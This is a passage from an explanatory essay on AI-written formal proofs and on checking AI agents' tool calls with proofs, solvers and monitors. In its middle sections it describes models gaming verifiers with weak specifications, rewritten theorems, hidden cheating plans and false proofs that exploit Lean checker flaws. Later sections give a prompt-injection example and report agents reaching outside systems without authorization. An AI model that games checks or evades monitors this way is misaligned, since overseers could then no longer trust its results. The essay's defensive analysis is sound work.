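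To test the specifications, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into copies of the program. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version violated a security theorem. The specifications are therefore strong enough to exclude those two bugs, but two are too few to estimate how many unknown bugs they would miss. The team found no new vulnerabilities in the code it verified, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

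### What proofs cost now

Each of these projects was much faster than older ones, but few of them published enough to calculate a saving.

| Project | Published effort | Older effort for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp, FrodoKEM only | About 6 hours of supervision | About 240 working hours for a junior developer |
| Ho and colleagues, one additional algorithm | About a week for an agent and a few days of human review | About six months for one part of ML-KEM, early in the same project |
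| AlphaProof Code | Four weeks, cost not disclosed | None for the same program |

Philipp's first three modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees. The widely quoted 20- to 40-fold saving comes from the FrodoKEM row. Dividing 240 by 6 gives 40, and including the time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions lowers it to about 20. Philipp calls this single comparison "illustrative only". The comparison is for a proof that the code has no run-time errors, so it gives no estimate for a functional correctness proof like seL4's.

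Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a saving because their tools and the agents changed throughout the project. Some of the speed of their later work comes from libraries and automation that people built in the first months.

The four weeks for Signal are calendar time, so the figure can't be compared with seL4's without knowing how many people took part. A team of ten, for example, would spend about 40 person-weeks in that time. The agents' computing costs are also unknown. Signal's developers had already verified some parts of the code, which made the analysis faster.

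CompCert may offer the clearest comparison of work with and without AI agents. The original proof took six person-years, and *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported the compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. But the agents started from an existing design and proof, for which people had already found the hard invariants. *Vero* suggests that finding such invariants is the hardest part for agents.

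Even with these reservations, AI does seem to have greatly reduced the effort of producing verified software. Three separate teams, using different models and proof tools, finished work in days or weeks that would once have been a research project. The reduction probably matters as much for maintenance as for new code. Ho and colleagues report that the agents relieve them of much of the tedious work of repairing proofs when the code or the tools change.

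Checking can still be slow. A full GNATprove run on Philipp's collection takes hours, because the solvers have to search for the proofs again. A host that received a new version every few minutes could not keep up. Such a host would do better to receive a finished proof with each version and verify it with a small checker, as in proof-carrying code.

### Does the difficulty move to the specification?

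Kleppmann predicted that the difficulty would move from writing proofs to writing specifications, and this is largely right for functional correctness. In Philipp's project, the swapped SSH fields and the FrodoKEM error survived because the specification was missing or wrong, and better proof search would not have found either error. Ho and colleagues report that people now spend more of their time on the specifications and the main theorems.

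Models can draft specifications too, but their mistakes may be hard to spot. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026), agents translated research papers about quantum cryptography into Lean. One of their definitions computed the secret key from Alice's and Bob's strings combined, although neither party had both. Nobody could have run this protocol, so any theorem about it would have been useless in practice. A review by humans and AI caught the error.

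The prediction fits less well where the proof obligations come from the programming language. GNATprove uses the rules of SPARK to generate the obligations for ruling out overflows and bad memory accesses, so nobody has to write a specification for them. Making proofs easier to produce therefore extends these guarantees to more software with little extra human work. The guarantees also rule out many of the faults that hostile inputs exploit, but not errors like the swapped SSH fields.

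Proof search also remains hard in some cases. Ye and colleagues supplied reviewed specifications for all 43 projects, and every agent failed on ten of them in both modes. Agents could also prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code violated it, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed and helped improve the specifications.

Reading specifications takes time even when a machine checks everything else. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 130 hours to read the 26,000 trusted lines of the Signal proof. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications with their English text and test values. Experts would then review each specification once, and every later project could reuse it. This would suit cryptography, where thousands of programs implement the same few standards. A bank's own payment rules have no such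 standard, so someone at the bank would still have to remember the fee of 3.

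## Can an untrusted author fool the specification or the checker?

An honest author who makes a mistake in a proof is unlikely to make the one mistake that the proof checker misses. Suppose the checker has a flaw that only one honest proof in a million runs into. A team that writes 1,000 proofs then has about a 0.1 percent chance of running into it. Now suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning and rewards it when the checker accepts its proof, which makes similar proofs more frequent. In ten million attempts, the model would run into the flaw about ten times by chance, and each time the training would reinforce proofs that exploit it. A loose specification is usually much easier to find than a flaw in the checker.

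A model can fool the specification or the checker without intending to deceive. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it.

### Specifications that a useless program can meet

Suppose the specification of a sorting routine has only one requirement:

`the output is in ascending order`

A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The repair is to add a second requirement:

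`the output is a permutation of the input`

A specification for sorting requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For the input [3, 1, 3], only [1, 3, 3] meets both requirements. If the second requirement were only that the same numbers appear in both lists, [1, 3] would also be allowed, and a program sorting a list of payments could drop one of two equal payments.

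A specification can also hold only because its precondition never does. Suppose the bank wants its payment routine to require a balance of at least 3, but someone types `<` instead of `≥`:

`amount ≥ 1 and amount + 3 ≤ balance and balance < 3`

The first two conditions imply that the balance is at least 4, so no account can meet all three. Hoare's P{Q}R covers only runs that start with the precondition P true, and no run can do so here. Every program therefore meets the specification vacuously, including one that sends the whole balance to its author.

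### What training against a verifier has produced

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write Dafny programs, with the verifier's result as its reward. Some tasks had such weak postconditions that a program could return the same constant for every input and pass. Other tasks accidentally included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. The verifier made no error in either case. The researchers planned to select training tasks more strictly in response.

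A model that writes its own specification has even more ways to do this. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications for existing code. The postcondition `ensures true`, which always holds, verifies at once and can score higher than a meaningful specification, which may fail to verify. SpecRL therefore gives no reward for this postcondition or for `requires false`, a precondition that never holds. It also gives none if the model changes the code or tells the verifier to assume something without proof. But a filter that only looked for these phrases would miss the bank's three contradictory conditions.

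A model can also fool a checker outside program verification. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) covers tasks that ask for a general rule to separate two groups of examples. A model can instead list the members of each group, and a verifier that tests only those examples will accept the list. Renaming the objects in the problem can expose this, because only a general rule still works afterwards.

A model can also alter the statement it was supposed to prove. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one without proving the two equivalent. Jones made this remark on a mailing list and gave no rate. Any rate would depend on the tasks as well as the model, because a model can exploit weak specifications only in tasks that have them.

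### Testing the specification

The host can keep an untrusted author from altering the specification by writing it before the author sees the task and later comparing the proved statement with its own copy. The author then can't drop the permutation requirement from the specification of a sorting routine. This does not help if the host forgot to include that requirement.

The host can look for missing requirements by testing the specification on known inputs before anyone writes a program. For the input [3, 1, 2], the specification should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject [], [1, 2] and [3, 1, 2]. The original one-line specification wrongly accepts [] and [1, 2]. The test catches only the kinds of wrong output that someone thought to include.

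Another test is to plant a bug in a correct program and check that verification now fails. If it still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover the damaged behaviour. Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification this way by disabling the system's duplicate detection. A failed proof doesn't establish that the specification rules out the bug, though, because even a harmless edit can break a proof. A proof that the faulty program violates the specification is conclusive, and AlphaProof Code produced such proofs for two old Signal bugs.

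Neither test reliably finds a vacuous precondition, because the tester may try only the outputs. The host can find one by requiring example inputs that meet the precondition. Once the bank's typing error is corrected, an amount of 1 and a balance of 4 meet it. One example does not show that the precondition covers enough cases, since "the balance is exactly 4" can also be met but excludes nearly every customer. A stronger check is to prove that the precondition holds wherever the host's own code calls the routine.

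Human review is the only one of these checks that compares the specification with what people actually want. The reviewer has to read the definitions as well as the theorem. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that a theorem about multiplication means something else if the system's definition of multiplication is wrong. A hostile author who supplies the definitions could define "permutation" so that any two lists count as permutations of each other. The sorting theorem would then look right, but the routine could return an empty list.

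Some training and test systems combine several checks. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses 500 real software issues. In its strictest settings, a repair counts only if it passes hidden tests, an implementation is verified against its specification, and at least two of three adversarial auditors agree that the verified implementation corresponds to the submitted repair. Without the auditors, a model could verify a simplified program and submit a different one.

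*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) also audits what the model submits, and the audit can overrule the verifier. The audit excludes the model's reasoning because earlier research found that penalizing a model for visible plans to cheat can teach it to hide them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the verifier before training. Its examples include verifiers that accept a program's printed output as evidence that the code is correct. This seems to take the least effort of the three measures, since it can remove a flaw before any model has learned to exploit it.

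### Ways around the proof checker

Even when a specification is right, the proof can be worthless. Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

An untrusted author could add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A single false axiom lets the author prove anything. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any other needs an explanation.

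The same command finds unfinished proofs. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean warns about that theorem, but the editor still marks a later theorem as successful even if it relies on the unfinished one. The command lists `sorry` because Lean treats it as an axiom. In the libcrux dispute, the admitted modules played the same role as `sorry`, and a routine audit of this kind would have found them.

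Trusted evaluation is a third danger. If a proof needs a long calculation, the proof checker can work through it step by step, or Lean can compile the calculation, run it and trust the result. Compiling is faster but adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a text-handling function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. This mismatch was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. As with the overflow in Lean's runtime, the proof checker was not at fault. The proof's list of axioms showed that it relied on compiled code, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

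Finally, a Lean file can run programs of its own while Lean builds it. A hostile file could change how Lean reads the theorem's statement, or record a theorem that the checker never saw. Lean offers a tool called comparator against this:

1. The host writes the statement in a trusted file and lists the axioms it permits.
2. Comparator builds the author's files in a sandbox and exports the definitions and proofs as plain data, which can't run.
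3. Outside the sandbox, a proof checker goes through the data, and comparator confirms that the proved statement matches the host's.

The host still has to trust the sandbox, comparator, the proof checker, Lean's logic and its own statement.

### Soundness errors found in 2026

A soundness error makes the proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the error required hostile code in the same process as the checker, so comparator users were safe.

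Comparator did not protect against the next bug. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which skybrian excerpts, explains that Lean's checker had skipped a check on part of a complicated data type. Lean's usual front end makes that check, but a hostile program can bypass the front end. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a small example on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

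The proof also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda made the check that Lean's checker lacked, but it had an unrelated flaw, and the false proof exploited both flaws. Nanoda's flaw had been public and fixed for about a week, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's flaw. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the flaw in Lean's checker because its developers had copied that part of the design.

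The release of 10 August fixed five definite soundness errors, including the two from July. According to Lean's notes, two of the five affected comparator users who did not also run an external checker. OpenAI then used internal models to look for more. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three ways to prove a false statement, and Lean's release of 14 September repaired them:

| Flaw | Repair | Other checkers |
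|---|---|---|
| The checker combined stored answers about whether expressions were equal, so its next answer could depend on the order of earlier questions. | Store each answer separately. | Nanoda rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from this. |
| When the checker could not tell whether something was a logical statement, it assumed it was not. | Reject the proof in that case. | Nanoda accepted the false proof. Lean4lean probably would not have. |
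| A 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime could wrap round and corrupt the checker's memory. | Freeze the counter when it overflows. | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected. |

All three errors needed deliberately constructed input, and the last also needed at least 18 GB of free memory, so people who check only their own proofs had little reason to worry. OpenAI's search fairly imitates what a hostile author would do to a host that accepts proofs from an untrusted model, and it succeeded three times. The search gives no estimate of how many errors remain.

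Other systems, including automatic solvers, have had soundness errors too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz case, mentions errors in Isabelle. *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, by the software company TBTL, describes a misplaced overflow check that could invalidate the verification of cryptographic programs. If a solver supplies a proof that a small checker can confirm, as in BCF, the checker rejects the proof when such an error occurs, which prevents a false guarantee.

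### Checking one proof with several programs

Nanoda's record shows that a second checker helps, but it isn't fully independent of the first. Its developers can make the same mistake as Lean's, and an untrusted author can search for a single proof that exploits a different mistake in each checker. Lean's later guidance recommends running comparator with external checkers in high-risk cases, and names "unaligned AI" as one of them.

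The largest such check so far followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. This 1859 conjecture concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands it.

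Within a day, volunteers had compared the proof's statement of the Riemann hypothesis with the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two separate tools found the statements identical and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. Several checkers then accepted an export of the proof that could not run code. This was a favourable case because the specification was older than the proof and mathematicians had studied it for years, while a bank's payment rules, for example, rarely get that much attention.

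Practitioners disagree about how long a false proof could survive such scrutiny. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and mislead experts for at least 48 hours. Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and Lean is an attractive place to train them. He and Thomas warn that a model trained to get past both Lean's proof checker and an AI company's monitoring agents could probably fool many people too.

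Thomas also expects more soundness errors, but he thinks experts would catch the false proof sooner. They can inspect the exported data in many ways, and a trick that gets past one tool tends to break another. For example, the data type in the Collatz proof causes an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source. He is less confident about misleading definitions. These seem a better option for an attacker, since no proof checker can detect a definition that is valid but means the wrong thing.

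### Verified checkers and Gödel's theorem

One can also prove that a single checker is correct instead of adding more checkers. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean, so that Lean can be used to prove theorems about it. The checker could check all of Mathlib and was 20 to 50 percent slower than the official one. The first proofs covered only parts of the checker, and complicated data types, the source of the Collatz flaw, are among the last parts to be formalized. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two newer checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

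It is possible to prove that a checker accepts only steps that the rules of its logic allow. This is ordinary functional correctness. To conclude that it never accepts a false statement, we also need the rules themselves to be consistent, which means that they never lead to a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what Lean can prove about that:

1. Suppose Lean proves that a checker for its full logic never accepts a proof of 0 = 1.
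2. The checker accepts every proof that follows the rules, so Lean has now proved that its own logic is consistent.
3. Gödel showed that a consistent system with basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Lean's logic would therefore be inconsistent.

An inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent, so such a proof would be no reassurance. Lean can still prove the soundness of a checker for a weaker logic, and a stronger system can prove that Lean's logic is consistent. But the stronger system's consistency is then an assumption, and proving it would require a stronger system again. (The same limit causes trouble for a program that must trust its successors' proofs.)

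This is a small risk for most hosts. Lean's logic is only slightly stronger than the set theory commonly used as the foundation of mathematics, so mathematicians already accept nearly everything the host has to assume. The errors of 2026 were all in programs, not in the logic.

The proof that a checker is correct also needs a checker. If Lean's official checker checks the proof about lean4lean, a soundness error in it could let through a false claim that lean4lean is correct. Checking the same proof with an unrelated checker makes this less likely. Lean4lean also runs on Lean's runtime, so a complete proof of its source code would not have ruled out the counter error. Candle, a verified checker that Kumar helped write for a simpler logic, avoids much of this problem because CakeML compiles it and its proof covers the machine code.

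## Can an agent be made to prove each action safe?

An AI agent is usually a short ordinary program wrapped around a large neural network. The program sends the network a record of the task so far, and the network replies with a tool call, such as a payment or an email. The program then carries out the call and adds the result to the record. The methods of the earlier sections could be used to verify this program, for example by proving that it passes every call to the right tool with its arguments unchanged. That proof would not rule out harmful calls, such as a payment that empties the user's account.

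The network is a program too, and we could in principle prove that it multiplies its billions of numbers correctly, but that wouldn't help much because nobody has a specification of which texts should lead to which calls. Some of the text also comes from emails and web pages, where a hostile author can plant instructions for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, add that the number of states to consider explodes when one tries to verify a large network directly. Unsafe actions are a practical concern, since agents at more than one AI laboratory reached outside systems without authorization in 2026.

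If the agent can affect the world only through tool calls, the host does not need to analyse the network. A reference monitor at that boundary receives each action as the name of a tool and a few arguments. It can check a payment of 900 against a limit of 2,000 regardless of why the network proposed it. seL4 confines a hostile driver in the same way, but at kernel calls instead of tool calls.

### Fixed rules

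The simplest monitor is a policy engine, which permits or refuses each call according to rules written in advance. Cedar, a language Amazon developed for such rules, has permissions and prohibitions. Its developers wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved that the model refuses any request that no permission covers, and that one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust. As Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi note in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), this approach proves properties of a model and then tests whether the implementation agrees with it. An automatic solver can also compare two versions of a Cedar rule set and look for a request that only one permits, which helps catch edits that permit more than intended.

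None of this shows that the rules prevent the harm their author had in mind. Suppose a company wants to limit its agent to 500 a day and writes the rule "no transfer above 500". In a test by Wu and colleagues, an agent transferred 350 and then tried to transfer another 250. The company's rule would permit both transfers, which total 600, even if the engine had been proved to enforce the rule correctly.

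Making the rule depend on the day's total fixes this, but other harmful sequences need other fixes. In a second test, the agent could read confidential files while on an internal network and could also switch to the public internet. Each step is harmless alone, but together they leak the files. To stop this, the engine has to remember that the agent has read something confidential, as the two-state monitor that forbids sending after reading does. FORGE, another policy system, supports rules about past calls, but its users still have to think of the dangerous sequences in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this to driving, where it is easy to say that a car must not crash but much harder to list every situation in which accelerating would lead to a crash.

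### Deriving the proof obligation

The Proof-Carrying Contracts design avoids the list. The people involved write down only what must stay true, and the host works out what must be proved for each call. As in proof-carrying code, the untrusted side finds the proof and the host checks it.

A contract has these parts:

- The state records the relevant facts, such as the money committed so far and the documents sent.
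- The clauses are conditions on the state that must hold at every moment.
- The view is the part of the state that the agent may see.
- Each tool has a model, which lists every state that could occur during a call or after it. Together the tool models form a world model, a formal description of how the environment responds to actions.
- The control step is a routine that only the host can run. It starts the contract, keeps the clauses true between calls and closes the contract when necessary.

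The agent runs in a sandbox called the Airlock, which also holds the passwords, money and documents that the contract protects. Anyone can operate the Airlock, because both parties check which program it runs before they sign. A call then goes as follows:

1. The Airlock publishes the current view.
2. The agent chooses a call and attaches a proof, written in Lean in the existing implementation.
3. The Airlock derives the proof obligation itself, from the clauses, the tool's model and the view.
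4. If the proof checker accepts the proof, the Airlock carries out the call and reads the new state. If not, nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

For a call with a given input, the obligation is:

```
for every state s that satisfies the clauses and has the published view:
    the model allows at least one outcome of the call from s, and
    every outcome that the model allows satisfies the clauses
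```

The first line covers hidden information. If the agent can see only that an account holds at least 100, it has to prove that its payment is safe even if the balance is exactly 100.

The second line prevents a vacuous proof. Suppose the model of a payment describes only positive amounts. It lists no outcomes for a payment of −50, so "every outcome satisfies the clauses" is trivially true. The Airlock still refuses the call because it also requires at least one outcome.

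The third line covers states during a call as well as at its end. For example, a payment provider may charge the account before it sends a confirmation, and the clauses must hold between the charge and the confirmation.

This obligation is Dijkstra's weakest precondition, extended to everything the agent cannot see. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any rule that safely admits calls based on the view implies this obligation. So the design is no stricter than safety requires, relative to the models. It can still refuse a call that would have been harmless, because a cautious model includes outcomes that never happen.

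### Changes while the agent is thinking

An agent may need several seconds to write a proof, and the account can change in that time. Each request therefore includes the number of control steps the proof allows for, and the proof must hold for every state those steps could lead to.

Suppose the view shows a balance of 100, the bank charges a fee of 3 per payment, and a subscription may take up to 2 during each control step and during each call. If the agent allows for five control steps, the balance may have fallen to 90 when the payment starts, and the subscription may take another 2 while it runs. The agent must prove `amount + 3 + 2 ≤ 90`, so the largest payment is 85. A proof that allows for no control steps would cover a payment of 95, but it would expire at the next step. An agent with a slow prover must allow for more steps, so it can prove fewer actions safe.

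Two payments that arrive together can't both use the same balance, because the Airlock runs one call at a time and rejects any proof based on a view from before the last call. If we ignore the subscription, a first payment of 60 reduces the balance by 63, from 100 to 37. The second payment then requires a proof that 63 ≤ 37, which doesn't exist.

### A travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the design with a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent has to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

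- The bookings commit at most 2,000 euros in total, including fees.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so both sides agree on an "expert", here an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro fee, separate from the travel budget. The agency gets the fee if its agent proves that all three nights have confirmed bookings and the visa has been granted. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

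The agent in the example serves someone else's interests. One hotel, the Belvedere, pays the agency a commission. The table shows only the part of the obligations that determines the result.

| Call | What the agent must prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, night 1, 260 euros | 260 ≤ 2,000, and the Belvedere has a rating of at least 7 | Refused, because it has no rating |
| Rate the Belvedere | Recording a rating breaks no clause | Accepted, and the rating is 5 |
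| Rate the Belvedere again | The same | Accepted, and the recorded 5 comes back |
| Rate the Aurora | The same | Accepted, and the rating is 8 |
| Book the Aurora, night 1, 900 euros | 900 ≤ 2,000, and 8 ≥ 7 | Accepted, which leaves 1,100 euros |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | The address is the consulate's | Refused |
| Claim the fee before the visa arrives | The goal holds | Refused |
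| Claim the fee after the visa arrives | The goal holds | Accepted, and the agency gets 300 euros |

The email about the passport was a prompt injection. The Airlock doesn't detect the injection or the commission, but it doesn't need to, because both lead to calls without valid proofs. The agent also can't copy the passport into another message, because the passport's contents leave the Airlock only through tools that log the recipient.

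The clauses still allow a bad trip. After the first booking, the agent has 1,100 euros for two nights. It could book the Aurora again for 900, with a valid proof that 1,800 ≤ 2,000, leaving only 200 for the third night. If no hotel with a rating of 7 costs that little, the agent never reaches its goal. The family gets the 300-euro fee back but may have to pay for two nights of a trip it cannot take. This is again a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls, and no clause forbids the sequence. A tool that books all three nights in one call would prevent it.

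An ordinary policy engine that tracks spending and ratings could also check every obligation in the table, since it would only have to compare a few numbers and look up an address. The travel example therefore illustrates the design well but doesn't show that anyone needs proofs from the agent. A better example would be a call that installs a program, under a clause about what the program may do. By Rice's theorem, no engine can decide such calls in general, but the agent could supply a proof for the particular program.

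### What the theorems promise

The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every instant from when the contract starts until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction, like the one behind Hoare's loop condition. The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. After that, every control step and every accepted call keeps the clauses true while it runs and ends in a state that satisfies them.

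Another theorem concerns completion. A contract of the standard form ends in at most one of three ways:

- It is void, because the conditions for starting did not hold. The agent never gets to make a call.
- It is settled, because the agent proved that the goal holds. The Airlock then pays the agreed fee.
- It is terminated, because the control step found a reason to stop, such as a deadline. The Airlock then follows the agreed procedure, such as a refund.

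This protects the agency as well as the family. The goal is a precondition of the payment tool, so the agent can't collect the fee early, and the family can't withhold it once the agent has proved the goal.

If the contract has a deadline, either settlement or termination begins by then. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bank completes the transfer or that any other request ever succeeds. Those are liveness properties, while a deadline is a safety property, like the requirement that the lift arrive within two minutes.

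An agent that never finds a valid proof also satisfies the commitment theorem, so the design's usefulness depends on how often agents finish their tasks under it. Ciliberto and colleagues report no experiment that measures this. They say a good experiment should measure whether the contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs before their requests expire, and whether the system does useful work at an acceptable total cost. They also want completed tasks counted alongside violations, so that a system that refuses everything can't look successful. The benchmark results for AI-written proofs in earlier sections make it plausible that agents could prove obligations like those in the table, which mostly need routine arithmetic, but give little evidence about harder contracts under time pressure.

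### What the theorems assume

Ciliberto and colleagues provide a Lean version of their definitions and proofs. The theorems depend on seven assumptions, and the table lists how each could fail in the travel contract.

| Assumption | A way it could fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs. | The agent exploits a soundness error like those that people found in Lean in 2026. |
| The tool models include every state that can occur. | A hotel adds a tax that the booking model leaves out. |
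| The control step starts the contract safely and keeps the clauses true between calls. | The control step waits too long near the deadline. |
| The Airlock runs as designed. | It checks a proof for a payment of 90 and then pays 900. |
| The recorded state stays true of the world. | The record shows a room as reserved after the hotel has cancelled it. |
| The clauses express the protection that the parties want. | The flight and the hotel are on different dates. |
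| The agent has no other way to act. | The agent has its own internet connection and writes to the hotel directly. |

The main advantage of putting the check at the tool boundary is that none of the assumptions concerns the agent's intentions or abilities, so a host can examine them once and then admit any agent. But on every call the checker is exposed to the hostile author described in the last section, so the host has good reason to use the precautions given there, including a second checker.

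The assumption about tool models is probably the hardest to establish, because many tools depend on services that other companies run. Even the order of two steps inside a tool can matter. Suppose the booking tool records an expense only after the payment provider confirms it. The agent pays 900 euros, the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, and the record still shows 0. The agent can then prove that a second booking, for 1,500 euros, is within the limit, and the family may end up paying 2,400.

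The remedy is to record each payment before sending it and never delete the entry. If the connection fails, the 900 euros still count against the budget. The recorded total is an upper limit on what the provider can charge, as long as the provider accepts payments only through this tool and charges no more than the stated amounts. But if the first payment never reached the provider, 900 euros of the budget stay locked even though they were never spent.

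It also matters exactly what a record claims. If a hotel cancels a booking, "the hotel confirmed the booking on 3 May" is still true, but "the room is reserved" is not. A contract that relies on the room being reserved needs either a promise from the hotel or a model that includes cancellations. If the model allows the hotel to cancel at any time, the agent can't prove a goal that requires a reserved room.

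### The expert's verdict

The contract assumes that the expert's rating is correct, so the theorem guarantees only that the recorded rating is at least 7, and the hotel itself may be unpleasant. A hotel's owner could write a description designed to get a high rating from the AI model, and every later proof would still be valid.

Storing the first verdict prevents the simpler trick of asking the expert repeatedly until it gives a high enough rating. If a poor hotel had a 20 percent chance of a 7 each time the expert rated it, an agent that could ask ten times would have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one. But the contract reuses the stored rating only for the same hotel and the same evidence, so an agent that may choose which photos to submit could change one and try again. The parties should therefore fix the evidence too. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on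 borderline and adversarial examples before signing, which gives some confidence but no guarantee.

### No other channel

With isolation, each tool's model has to cover only the tool itself and whatever other people and services may do. Without it, the model would also have to include everything the agent might do by other routes while a call runs. If the agent could delete emails directly, for example, even the model of a tool that only reads emails would have to allow for emails disappearing. If the agent could break a clause directly, no call would have a valid proof, because every model would include the violation.

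Information can also leave through the agent's own network, which often runs on the servers of an AI company that receives everything the agent reads. The travel contract hides the passport from the agent but not the family's travel dates, so the company would receive those dates. The parties can either accept the company as a recipient of this information or run the network on a machine they control.

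Tools can also interfere with one another. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules, each with its tools, models and proofs, so that a new contract doesn't have to be built from scratch. The proofs for a payment module and a booking module still hold when the two are combined only if neither module causes changes that the other's model rules out. For instance, an earlier payment may go through during a booking call, so the payment module's model has to allow for charges while its own tools are idle.

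### Letting a solver decide

Wu and colleagues don't ask the agent for a proof. Their agent writes each action in a fixed format, such as "transfer, 250". A simple program without any AI translates this into a formula, and the solver Z3 looks for values that satisfy three things at once:

`current state and action and safety rules`

If there are values that satisfy the formula, the action runs. If the formula is contradictory, the host blocks the action. For the split transfer, the state records that 350 has gone out, and the action adds 250, making the new total 600. The rule limits the total to 500. No value is both equal to 600 and at most 500, so the host blocks the second transfer.

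However, a satisfiable formula shows only that the action could turn out safe. A host needs to know that it will turn out safe in every case. Suppose an account holds 100, the agent wants to pay 99, and the bank's fee is somewhere between 0 and 3. The solver gets:

`new balance = 100 − 99 − fee and 0 ≤ fee ≤ 3 and new balance ≥ 0`

A fee of 0 satisfies this, so the payment runs. If the real fee is 3, the account ends at −2.

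The right question is whether the rules can fail:

`current state and action and not (safety rules)`

Here the solver looks for a fee that makes the balance negative. It finds a fee of 2, which gives −1, so the host should refuse the payment. For a payment of 97, the solver finds no such fee, so the payment is safe in every case the formula allows. The host should also check that the state and the action don't contradict each other, because a contradiction caused by a faulty translation would make every action look safe. The two checks amount to the obligation in Proof-Carrying Contracts.

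The two questions have the same answer when the state and the action allow only one value for everything the rules mention. This is true of the prototype by Wu and colleagues, where amounts are fixed and each action has exactly one result. Their safety proof is therefore sound for the transfers they tested, as long as the translation is right. It would not hold if a hotel might add a fee or a price might change before the payment goes through. A second proof, in an appendix, shows that all the system's possible steps satisfy the rules, but it defines possible steps as those that satisfy the rules, so it gives no further evidence about the real environment.

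The choice of question also determines what happens when the translation contains a mistake, such as failing to connect the new total to the old one. In the original scheme, the solver can then pick a new total of 0, and the host permits every transfer. With the negated rules, the solver can pick a new total of 600, and the host refuses every transfer. People notice within a day that every transfer is refused, but they may not notice that every transfer is permitted until someone exploits it.

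Wu and colleagues tested their system on 90 cases with six models, but one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. Thirty cases were split transfers, 30 were attempts to change the rules or gain extra privileges, and 30 were harmless payments. A policy engine without memory stopped only half of the attacks for four of the other five models. A language model acting as judge stopped between 43 and 100 percent, depending on the model. The solver stopped every attack and let every harmless payment through. It took 0.44 milliseconds on average, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge.

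The speed is a useful result because it shows that a host can run such a check on every call. The perfect score is weaker evidence because all the attacks broke rules that the solver had been given, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed. Wu and colleagues call the test illustrative. They also warn that if the rules' author forgets a constraint, an agent can exploit the gap while obeying every rule.

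For contracts as simple as the travel example, giving a solver the corrected question seems more practical. The agent doesn't have to write proofs, so no request expires while it tries. The host has to trust the solver, which is much larger than a proof checker, but the host could have the solver produce a proof for a small checker, as BCF does in Linux. Proofs from the agent become worthwhile when the solver can't settle the question by itself.

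### Proofs for answers and memories

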